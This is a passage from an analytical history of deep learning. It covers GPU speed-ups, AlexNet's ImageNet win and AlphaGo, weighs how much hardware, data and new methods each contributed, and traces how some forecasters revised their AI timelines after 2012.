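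Geoffrey Hinton's group, also in Toronto, used CUDA that year to train a network to recognize speech. Understanding AI does not give a speed-up for this work, but the results were better than Hinton expected. He told an audience of a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then emailed Nvidia to ask for a free one, which the company refused. Hinton had believed in neural networks for decades, so his advice is weak evidence of what the rest of the field expected.

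### An old algorithm on a fast card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested the role of computing power more directly by asking whether deep networks simply needed more training time. These networks had seemed hard to train with plain backpropagation because the gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers.

In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280 graphics card. The card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as a quad-core CPU, which would have needed about six months. The network misread 35 of the test digits. The best earlier results, from more complex methods, were 39 and 40 errors.

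Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected methods that combine both to prevail. Their results only partly support this conclusion. With the same algorithm, errors fell from 49 to 35 as the network grew from 1.3 million to 12 million weights. But a network with nine hidden layers and 8.9 million weights did worse than one with 6.7 million, so size was not the only factor. Their best network misclassified only four fewer digits than the previous record, a difference that could easily be luck.

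Their method also rotated, stretched and warped the training digits before every epoch, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. Other researchers had introduced the warping technique in 2003. In a 2011 follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues wrote that these deformations were "essential" to stop the large networks from overfitting, or learning the training images too closely to do well on new ones.

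In the follow-up paper, a small network with 800 units in its middle layer misread about 180 test digits without the deformations and about 70 with them. The large network of 2010, which had nearly 20 times as many weights, misread 35. The deformations therefore removed about 110 errors, and the larger network removed about 35 more. These effects cannot be separated cleanly, because a large network needs the extra images, and training on them for long enough needed a GPU. Cireşan and colleagues showed that hardware could make an old algorithm competitive, but they did not show that hardware matters more than algorithms.

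### How much faster were GPUs?

The last column below shows how many years researchers would otherwise have waited for each speed-up, assuming that the GPU and CPU cost the same and that the price of computing halves every two years.

| Study | What the GPU was compared with | Speed-up | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Unnamed CPU, running a trained network | 20 | 9 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Basic code on a Pentium 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
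| | Intel's library on the same chip | 1.5 | 1 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Basic CPU code | 3.1 to 4.1 | 3 to 4 |
| | Rearranged code with a tuned library | About 1.3 | Under 1 |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Tuned library on a dual-core CPU | 13 to 73 | 7 to 12 |
| Krizhevsky, 2009 | Core 2 Duo, tuning not described | 125 to 150 | 14 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Core 2 Quad, tuning not described | 40 | 11 |

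A speed-up is a ratio, so slow CPU code raises it as much as fast GPU code does. CPU code can be slow because it uses only one core, handles one number at a time when the chip can handle four, or reads data in an inefficient order. In the Steinkraus experiment, the basic code read the weights in an inefficient order during the backward pass, and fixing that accounted for most of the benefit of Intel's library.

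Cireşan and colleagues do not say whether their CPU code used all four cores or the instructions that handle four numbers at once. If it used neither, a program that made perfect use of both could have run 16 times as fast, which would cut the GPU's advantage from 40 times to 2.5 times. No real program would gain that much, and they note that splitting this kind of training across cores is difficult, but the GPU's true advantage could still be well below 40 times.

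Even when the CPU runs a tuned library, the GPU's measured speed-up can depend heavily on network size. When Raina and colleagues moved from a network with 4 million weights to one with 37 million, the GPU's time rose 7.5-fold, roughly in line with the extra work. The CPU's time rose 31-fold, increasing the speed-up from 16 to 68. They credit the GPU's better use of parallelism on large networks, but their timings show that the increase came mainly from the CPU becoming less efficient. If the CPU had kept its earlier efficiency, the speed-up would have been about 19.

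GPU code can be badly tuned too. The first version that Coates and colleagues wrote ran at less than a third of their cards' top speed. A 40-fold speed-up also saved time for a researcher who was never going to write better CPU code. But the largest figures are probably too high as a measure of what the chips themselves contributed.

### Google's 16,000 cores and a cluster of GPUs

Google scaled up its neural networks with CPUs instead of graphics processors. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with 1 billion weights for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. They suspected that earlier networks had learned only simple features, such as edges, partly because slow training had forced researchers to shrink their models and datasets.

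The network trained on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos and learned to reproduce each image from a limited set of active features. The researchers then looked for single units that responded to particular objects. The best face unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always guessing "no face". Another unit responded to cats.

Scale was only part of the explanation. Le and colleagues gave simpler methods the same 1,000 machines for three days, and the best reached 72.5% on faces. They also trained the network to sort photographs from ImageNet, the collection Fei-Fei Li started, into about 22,000 categories. It got 15.8% right, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result. Without the training on unlabeled images it still got 13.6% right, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from training a large network on labeled images.

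Coates and colleagues, who included Andrew Ng from the Google project, then repeated the unlabeled experiment on GPUs.

| | Google | GPU cluster, repeat of Google's experiment | GPU cluster, largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days | About 3 days |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
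| Accuracy of best face unit | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy of best cat unit | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Neither paper gives a price. Google used 3,000 machine-days and the GPU cluster used about six, but the cost fell by less than 500-fold because each GPU machine held four graphics cards and a fast network connection. Coates and colleagues described the expense as "drastically reduced" and thought few researchers could have used anything like Google's system.

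Each GPU replaced about 1,300 CPU cores, far more than the chips' speeds alone would explain. Slow communication between machines is one likely reason. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying 250 million weights over an ordinary network takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU needs only milliseconds per image to compute their gradients. They bought faster network links and gave each GPU its own part of the neural network. The training also differed somewhat, with Google training all the layers together and Coates and colleagues training them one at a time.

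Le and colleagues noted that the human visual cortex still had a million times as many neurons and synapses as their network. Closing that gap would take twenty doublings, and the GPU cluster had made about three of them possible within a year or so. But the largest network was worse at picking out faces, bodies and cats than one a sixth of its size. Coates and colleagues thought it might take new algorithms to make use of networks that large. AlexNet had already shown, with two GPUs, that training on labeled images was a more productive use of the hardware.

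## 2012: what the ImageNet result showed

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among its five best guesses. The runner-up's error was 26.2%. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that Yann LeCun had used to read digits two decades earlier, but it had a thousand times as many weights as the network LeCun described in 1998. The contest was therefore a good test of whether neural networks had failed for lack of scale, though not a perfect one, because AlexNet also used several newer training methods.

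### How Li built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li had earlier put together 9,000 images in 101 categories, and found that her algorithms did better with larger and more varied collections. In 2007 she set out to cover every kind of object people commonly see, a number one vision scientist had estimated at about 30,000. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and kept the about 22,000 that name countable things. Understanding AI reports that a mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far".

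Labeling was the main obstacle. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. Li and Deng instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's images were collected and labeled. The team gathered candidate photographs from search engines, using queries in several languages. Workers read the definition of a category and picked out the images that matched it. Several workers voted on each image, and confusing categories needed more votes. An image might need five votes to be labeled a Burmese cat, but far fewer to be labeled a cat. When the organizers later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

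ImageNet grew to 14 million images but attracted little attention at first. Fei-Fei Li presented it as a poster instead of a talk at a 2009 conference, then turned part of it into an annual contest to get people interested.

### The contest before AlexNet

Contestants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. They had to label at least 100,000 test images without seeing the correct answers. Each image had one official label, but a photograph often shows several objects, so the rules allowed five guesses per image and accepted the answer if any of them matched. Random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5%.

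| Year | Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner: NEC Labs America and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner: Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up: University of Tokyo | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, using only the contest's images | 16.4% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, using extra images | 15.3% |

Eleven teams entered in 2010, with error rates as high as 78.7%. The winning program described each image with hand-designed features, such as measures of the edges and texture around a point, and a support vector machine learned to separate the categories from these. Xerox won in 2011 with a similar approach, against only three other teams. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for the algorithms of the time.

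Before AlexNet, the team that won a separate 2011 task, locating objects within images, had also used a GPU to train its support vector machine.

The 2012 contest had 107 registrations and 30 submissions, according to ImageNet's results slides. The runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, perhaps because the organizers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. Chance cannot explain AlexNet's lead. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's error rate and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up's.

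### AlexNet's design and its two scores

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever wrote *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) with Geoffrey Hinton when they were his graduate students in Toronto. The paper describes a network with eight layers and 60 million weights. Its input is a color image 224 pixels on each side. In the first layer, 96 filters, each a small grid of weights, slide across the image and respond to simple patterns such as an edge at a certain angle or a blob of color. Four more convolutional layers combine these responses into more complicated patterns. Three fully connected layers then turn the result into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network learned its filters from the labeled images, rather than having them designed by hand.

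Training took about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images and lasted five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each card. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers.

Some sources give AlexNet's error as 15.3% and others as 16.4% because the team submitted more than one entry. A single network got 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered the error to 16.4%. The team also trained two networks on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images and then on the contest's images. Adding these two to the average gave 15.3%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses 16.4%.

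The runner-up used only the contest's images, so the fairest comparison is AlexNet's top-5 error of 16.4% against the runner-up's 26.2%. Even a single network was eight points ahead. On a harder test with 10,184 categories, a slightly deeper version of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result.

### What each ingredient added

Krizhevsky and colleagues list the main features of their design in order of importance, starting with units that train faster. In older networks, each unit passed its summed input through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight barely changes the output, so the gradient is tiny and learning is slow. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, one common curve, the sigmoid, multiplies the gradient by at most a quarter in each layer. Over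 seven layers, this alone would shrink the gradient more than 16,000-fold. AlexNet used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient passes through an active ReLU unchanged.

| Ingredient | What it does | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | Keep gradients from shrinking | A small test network trained six times as fast |
| Second GPU | Makes room for twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.2 points off top-5 error |
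| Normalization | Damps a filter's response where neighboring filters respond strongly | 1.2 points off top-5 error |
| Overlapping pooling | Summarizes nearby responses in windows that overlap | 0.3 points off top-5 error |
| Shifted and mirrored images | Make 2,048 variants of each training image | No figure, but the network would have had to be much smaller |
| Color changes | Vary the color and brightness of training images | More than 1 point off top-1 error |
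| Dropout | Switches off half the units at random in two layers during training | No figure, but the network overfitted badly without it |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's single best guess is wrong. The figure for the second GPU is probably too low because the smaller network in that comparison kept full-sized layers at the end, where most of the weights are. Dropout roughly doubles the training time.

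The three measured gains in top-5 error total 2.7 points. Such gains do not add exactly, but without them a single network would still have an error rate of about 21%, five points lower than the runner-up's. Most of the lead must have come from training a large network on many images. ReLUs, dropout and the altered images mattered mainly because they made this training possible.

Depth mattered too. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the top-1 error by about two points, even though each contained only around 1% of the weights.

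### Counting the computation

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways, getting about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP from the number of operations and 5.0 × 10^17 from the running time. The estimates agree because the second assumes the GPUs ran at a third of their top speed, close to the roughly 31% implied by the operation count. The convolutional layers account for more than 90% of the operations but only about 4% of the weights, because the network reuses each filter at many positions.

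Both totals are for one network. The entry with 16.4% error used five networks, which took about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and the entry with 15.3% error added two more trained on far more images. Krizhevsky also spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. The usual figure for AlexNet's training compute therefore leaves out most of the computation behind the win.

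A good desktop processor of 2012 might have had four cores, each running 3.5 billion cycles per second and doing eight multiplications and eight additions per cycle. Its top speed would have been 4 × 3.5 billion × 16 = 224 billion FLOP/s, a seventh of one graphics card's. The time it would have taken to train one network depends on how well the code used the chip.

| Use of the processor | Speed | Time for 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP |
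|---|---|---|
| Half of top speed, with very good code | 112 billion FLOP/s | 7 weeks |
| 17% of top speed, OpenAI's usual assumption for CPUs | 38 billion FLOP/s | 5 months |
| One core, handling one number at a time | 7 billion FLOP/s | 2 years |

The middle row gives the most reasonable guess, five months per attempt, which is 26 times as long as the two cards took. At that rate, Krizhevsky could have trained two or three networks in his year of adjustments, whereas with the cards he had time for more than sixty. Understanding AI says the cards were "hundreds of times faster" than a CPU, but even the bottom row gives only about 140 times.

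The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how much sooner GPUs made the experiment affordable. If a processor cost about as much as one card, a card provided 13 times as much computation for the money. With the price of computation halving every two years, ordinary processors would have caught up about seven years later. The top and bottom rows give four and twelve years. GPUs let two students do the experiment at home years earlier than they otherwise could have, but a rich laboratory would not have needed to wait, since Google had trained a larger network on 16,000 CPU cores in 2011.

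### What was new apart from scale

| | LeCun's 1998 network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Filters per convolutional layer | 6 and 16 | 96 to 384 |
| Units in the wide layers near the end | 120 and 84 | 4,096 and 4,096 |

AlexNet has the same basic plan as the 1998 network but differs in more than size, so Understanding AI's conclusion that AlexNet was "simply far larger" is a little too simple. AlexNet also used ReLUs and dropout, which were both recent, and Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older kind of unit. They did not report how a 1998-style network would perform at AlexNet's size, so their results cannot fully separate the effect of scale from that of the new methods.

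ReLUs cut training time about sixfold on a small network and dropout doubled it, so together they made training about three times faster. Using two GPUs instead of a CPU made it about 26 times faster. By this rough comparison of computing time, hardware did more than the new methods to make a network of this size practical, although the comparison ignores dropout's main benefit, which was better accuracy on new images.

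The ImageNet dataset mattered at least as much as the GPUs did. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so the labels for 1.2 million images contain about 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million weights, or five for every bit. It therefore overfitted easily even on a dataset that was enormous for its time, and a network of its size would have been useless on the tens of thousands of images that most researchers used.

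More data also helped beyond that point. A network first trained on all 15 million images had an error rate of 16.6% on the contest's test, compared with 18.2% for the standard network. This network also had an extra layer, so the improvement was not due to data alone. Its error rate was close to that achieved by averaging the predictions of five networks trained without the extra images. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

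### Earlier wins and the dispute over credit

Convolutional networks had won contests with the help of GPUs before AlexNet. Between May 2011 and September 2012, networks from Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland won four image competitions. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite the group's work and call their own way of splitting a network across two GPUs "somewhat similar".

The argument over credit became bitter after LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature* in 2015. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked with Cireşan, answered with an open letter. In *Next lab meeting*, a message to a university mailing list, Sweeney (2015) wrote that many vision researchers were "furious" about the review and probably had some valid points, though one message is weak evidence of what the whole field thought.

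Cireşan's group has a strong claim to being the first to show that deep convolutional networks on GPUs could beat other methods in open competition. AlexNet did so in a contest with 1,000 categories of everyday photographs, a result that vision researchers found much harder to dismiss as a special case. Krizhevsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the people who spent years developing convolutional networks.

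The earlier wins also suggest that AlexNet was not a fluke. Two groups had reached similar designs on similar hardware within about a year of each other. If Krizhevsky had not entered in 2012, somebody else would probably have won ImageNet with a deep network soon after.

### Did AlexNet break the trend?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* tested whether the result was a sudden jump by calculating how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. It found three, four or six years, depending on the measure of progress. The winners' scores are enough to reproduce all three figures.

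| Measure | 2010 to 2011 | 2011 to AlexNet | Years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Down 2.4 points | Down 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 |
| Proportional fall in errors | 8.5% fewer | 36% fewer | 5.1 | 4 |
| Images per mistake | Up 0.33 | Up 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 |

Each value in the last column is one year less than the value in the column before it, because a year had passed since the 2011 contest. AI Impacts considers the second and third measures more plausible, since cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the measures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for.

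AI Impacts acknowledges that the baseline is weak. It consists of only two contests, held in 2010 and 2011, and the single interval between them cannot show whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down. The organizers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests.

Krizhevsky and colleagues' results on the 2010 images avoid the problem of changing categories. On those images, the 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, the best published result in 2011 was 25.7%, and AlexNet got 17.0%. By the same three calculations, AlexNet was about two and a half, three and a half and five years ahead.

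But the trend for the older methods could also include the 2012 runner-up. By that measure, they had improved by only two points in two years, and at that pace AlexNet was 10 to 17 years ahead. That is probably too high, since the dog breeds may have made the 2012 contest harder, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which two or three numbers go into the trend.

### How vision researchers reacted

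Computer vision researchers treated the result as far more than a few years of extra progress. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and others around the time of the contest, because neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers believed such a system needed careful design by hand. Li was incredulous when she saw the results, and recalls that most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact".

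Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to a packed room in Florence in October 2012. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". He was not a neutral judge, since he had developed this type of network himself.

The other contestants' behavior is better evidence. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Within months of the 2012 result, Google paid $44 million for the firm that Hinton and his two students had set up.

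Not everyone accepted deep learning immediately. In slides from June 2013, LeCun (2013) called it the "hottest topic in Computer Vision", but noted some resistance from the many researchers who designed features by hand. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* states that very few machine learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the change took a year or two in computer vision.

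This reaction makes more sense if researchers were responding to the method as well as the score. A gain in accuracy equal to three to six years of progress would not normally make people abandon the techniques they had built their careers on. But a method that most of them had ruled out had beaten all of theirs, and it looked likely to keep improving. They changed their minds about how to do computer vision, but this did not include a prediction of when human-level AI would arrive.

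### "Simply by waiting"

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested the results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". This was an undated forecast that error would fall as hardware and data grew, even without new ideas. It would have been wrong if larger networks had stopped improving.

Moravec had also reasoned from the falling price of computers, but he had to assume that suitable programs would appear by the time the hardware was ready. Krizhevsky and colleagues already had a program whose accuracy rose as they gave it more computation and data. Anyone who accepted their claim could use the trend in chip prices to predict how the network would improve. The claim covered only image recognition, so extending it to advanced AI in general required assuming that other abilities would respond to scale in the same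 way.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* did not estimate how fast the improvement would come, but its experiment with a second GPU suggests that waiting for faster GPUs alone might have been slow. Doubling the filters removed about one error in fifteen. At that rate, AlexNet would have needed about 18 more doublings to reach 5.1%, the error of the better human annotator in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. With one doubling every two years, that would have taken more than 35 years.

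This is a crude estimate, because extra filters are only one way to use more computation, but networks reached human accuracy on this test in 2015. The 2017 epilogue attributes the progress since 2012 to better hardware and more layers, but also to "a host of technical advances".

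## 2013 to 2019: deep learning spreads and some people revise early

In the four years after AlexNet, deep networks greatly improved speech recognition, translation and game playing as well as image recognition. A few people and organizations decided that advanced AI might arrive sooner than they had thought. They seldom gave a probability both before and after changing their minds, so their statements show the direction of the change better than its size.

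### ImageNet after AlexNet

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, using only the contest's images | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, from Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, from Microsoft | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, from a Chinese government institute | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet, from Momenta and the University of Oxford | 2.3% |

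All these winners used deep convolutional networks, as most teams did from 2013 on. In practice these networks needed GPUs, but only a few. OpenAI found that most of the leading results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, because few researchers could train on more.

Errors fell by more than 40% in both 2014 and 2015, compared with 8.5% between the first two contests. Extra computation contributed, but better designs must have supplied much of the gain. AlexNet had 8 layers and ResNet had 152, which its designers made trainable by adding shortcuts that carry signals and gradients past layers. ResNet did about 15 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, or roughly four doublings, whereas AlexNet's experiment with a second GPU had suggested that reaching human accuracy would take about 18.

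The usual human benchmark on ImageNet, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from one person who practiced on a few hundred images and then labeled 1,500. With a sample that small, the person's true error rate could easily be from 4% to 6%. AI Impacts had five untrained people try the task with no time limit, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. By that standard, AlexNet in 2012 was already better than a typical beginner. Nobody knows how well a talented person could do after long training, because people don't practice sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The test also rewards knowing dog breeds, so a network that beats the annotator doesn't necessarily see better than a person.

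### Speech, translation and Atari

Speech recognition had started to improve before AlexNet. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls, older statistical methods had an error rate of about 24% in 2011. Deep networks cut it to about 16% that year and 8% by 2015, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In late 2015 Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu, beat human transcribers on three of four tests.

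Geoffrey Hinton told VentureBeat in 2022 that he had expected the progress made in machine translation in 2014 to take "many more years". He also said that the decade's success was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware". He was speaking from memory and didn't give the date he had originally expected.

Games were a test of whether the same method could learn different tasks. By 2014 DeepMind had a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from raw screen pixels (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). It used deep Q-learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to estimate how many points each move will eventually bring. DeepMind trained a new network for each game but did not tune the program for each one. Programs were close to human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, and by March 2016 their average score across games was about six times the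 human level, though a few very high scores pulled up that average.

### How AlphaGo worked

Go was a harder problem for computers than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves. No program can examine more than a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, and it is hard to write rules for judging who is ahead.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. The first, a policy network, suggested promising moves. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from online games between strong amateurs, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44%. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The second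 kind, a value network, estimated who would win from a given position. The team trained it on games between copies of the improved policy network.

During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead along the moves that the policy network favored. It scored each position it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast simulated game. After thousands of these simulations, it played the move it had explored most often.

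In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, though Fan won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

### How much of the surprise was compute?

Training AlphaGo's networks took 50 GPUs about 29 days, or 1,450 GPU-days, which is about 130 times the 11 GPU-days that AlexNet took. The difference in computation was even larger, because GPUs had become faster and this total leaves out the games that AlphaGo played to produce training data for the value network.

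Silver and colleagues also tested how AlphaGo's strength depended on the hardware it used during play. They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo without its neural networks | 48 | 0 | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program they tested | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
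| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Miles Brundage used these results to argue that people should be somewhat less impressed by the jump in strength. With one GPU, he wrote, AlphaGo would have been only slightly better than Crazy Stone. Earlier programs had run on small clusters, so comparing them with AlphaGo on hundreds of GPUs doesn't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more hardware.

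Brundage is right about the comparison, but the one-GPU version probably understates the networks' strength. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, while the next six together added only 152, most likely because the search with one GPU spent most of its time waiting for the networks to evaluate positions. With two GPUs, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 809 points, enough to win about 99% of games. Facebook's Go program also showed that hardware alone was not enough, since it used up to 64 GPUs and reached a lower amateur rank than Crazy Stone.

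The large cluster mattered more for the match against Fan Hui. On one machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo's rating was almost the same as Fan's 2,908, while the version that played him was rated 232 points higher. The extra hardware may have turned an even contest into a 5–0 win, but the networks, which GPUs had made practical to train and run, had already put AlphaGo far ahead of every earlier program.

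Brundage named two other factors, data and effort. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's had one or two. He wondered how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues answered that question in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) with AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself. AlphaZero followed two months later and also taught itself chess and shogi (Japanese chess), according to a University of Alberta timeline of computer Go.

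### What experts had forecast for Go

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a win over a professional at Go was "at least a decade away". They cite three works for this. Two were published in 2000 and 2002, when a win was in fact that far off. The third is a 2014 article in *Wired*, in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions.

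Other forecasts were better. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, wrote in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in programs' rankings and predicted 2015, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

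Yamashita was partly lucky, since progress slowed after 2011 and the same calculation a few years later would probably have given a later date. Experts could also correctly predict that computers would master Go but misjudge the method. Eighteen months before DeepMind announced its neural networks, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, expected the breakthrough to come from programs that use randomness. AlphaGo did use random simulation, but the version without neural networks was weaker than the Go program Crazy Stone.

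Compute trends also gave a reasonable forecast of the match against Lee. Between 8 and 280 GPUs, AlphaGo gained about 54 rating points each time the number of GPUs doubled. The tests allowed two seconds per move and the match would allow about five minutes, which is about seven more doublings of computation. At that rate, the version that beat Fan Hui would reach about 3,500, roughly Lee's rating. Brundage published a projection of this kind the day before the match and gave AlphaGo a very good chance. DeepMind had also spent five months improving the program, so the result doesn't show that extra computation alone would have been enough.

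### Open Philanthropy, 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky, who led the Open Philanthropy Project, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This standard is generally easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because AI could meet it by greatly speeding up science while remaining worse than people at many tasks. Open Philanthropy later restated the estimate as at least 10% by 2036.

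Karnofsky's estimate was cautious beside Legg's 2009 forecast, which implied a chance of at least 90% by the same year. He offered 10% as a minimum and was confident only that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. But he meant the 10% as a real estimate. For comparison, he put the chance at no more than 5% that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

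Karnofsky began by asking how many separate discoveries advanced AI would need. Progress would be slow if reading papers, designing experiments and handling objects all required different algorithms, but it could be fast if a few general methods covered most of them. He thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view, and that deep learning's spread from images to speech and games was some evidence that a few methods would do. He thought it possible that one to three more advances as general as deep learning would be enough.

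Karnofsky then relied on three young researchers he knew well: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the main kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked. The list was not especially long, and no item clearly needed decades of work. Their combined judgment suggested a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky admitted that his advisers were friends, not a representative sample, and that most of the conversations behind his view were undocumented.

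Hardware trends had little direct influence on Karnofsky, who was swayed more by recent results and his advisers' opinions. A companion study by Luke Muehlhauser (2016) had reviewed forecasts of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power, and Karnofsky concluded from it that they might already do so. He said he would have thought quite differently if that point had still been several decades away.

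It is hard to say how far Karnofsky's timelines moved, because he gave no earlier probability to compare with the 10%. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that he had changed his mind "fairly dramatically" about the importance of risks from advanced AI, but he could have changed his priorities without changing his timelines.

### MIRI, 2017

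The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, reports that MIRI's researchers on average gave a "moderately higher probability" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that AGI would not exist by then. MIRI didn't publish the old or new figure.

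Three of MIRI's four main reasons were that AI research was attracting more funding and talent, that leading laboratories now named AGI as their goal, and that such research was starting to look profitable. These are reasons to expect faster progress, but they also mean that MIRI was partly responding to other people's optimism.

AlphaGo was the fourth reason. MIRI's staff were impressed that fairly general methods, with "copious compute", had met so few obstacles in a game that people found so difficult, though they did not consider AlphaGo a large conceptual advance. They therefore lowered their estimate of how many new ideas AI would need to match people in other areas. Of all the revisions in this period, this one comes closest to a change of mind about scaling. However, it rested on a single result, in a game with exact rules, unlimited practice and a clear signal of whether the program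 had won.

### The founders of OpenAI

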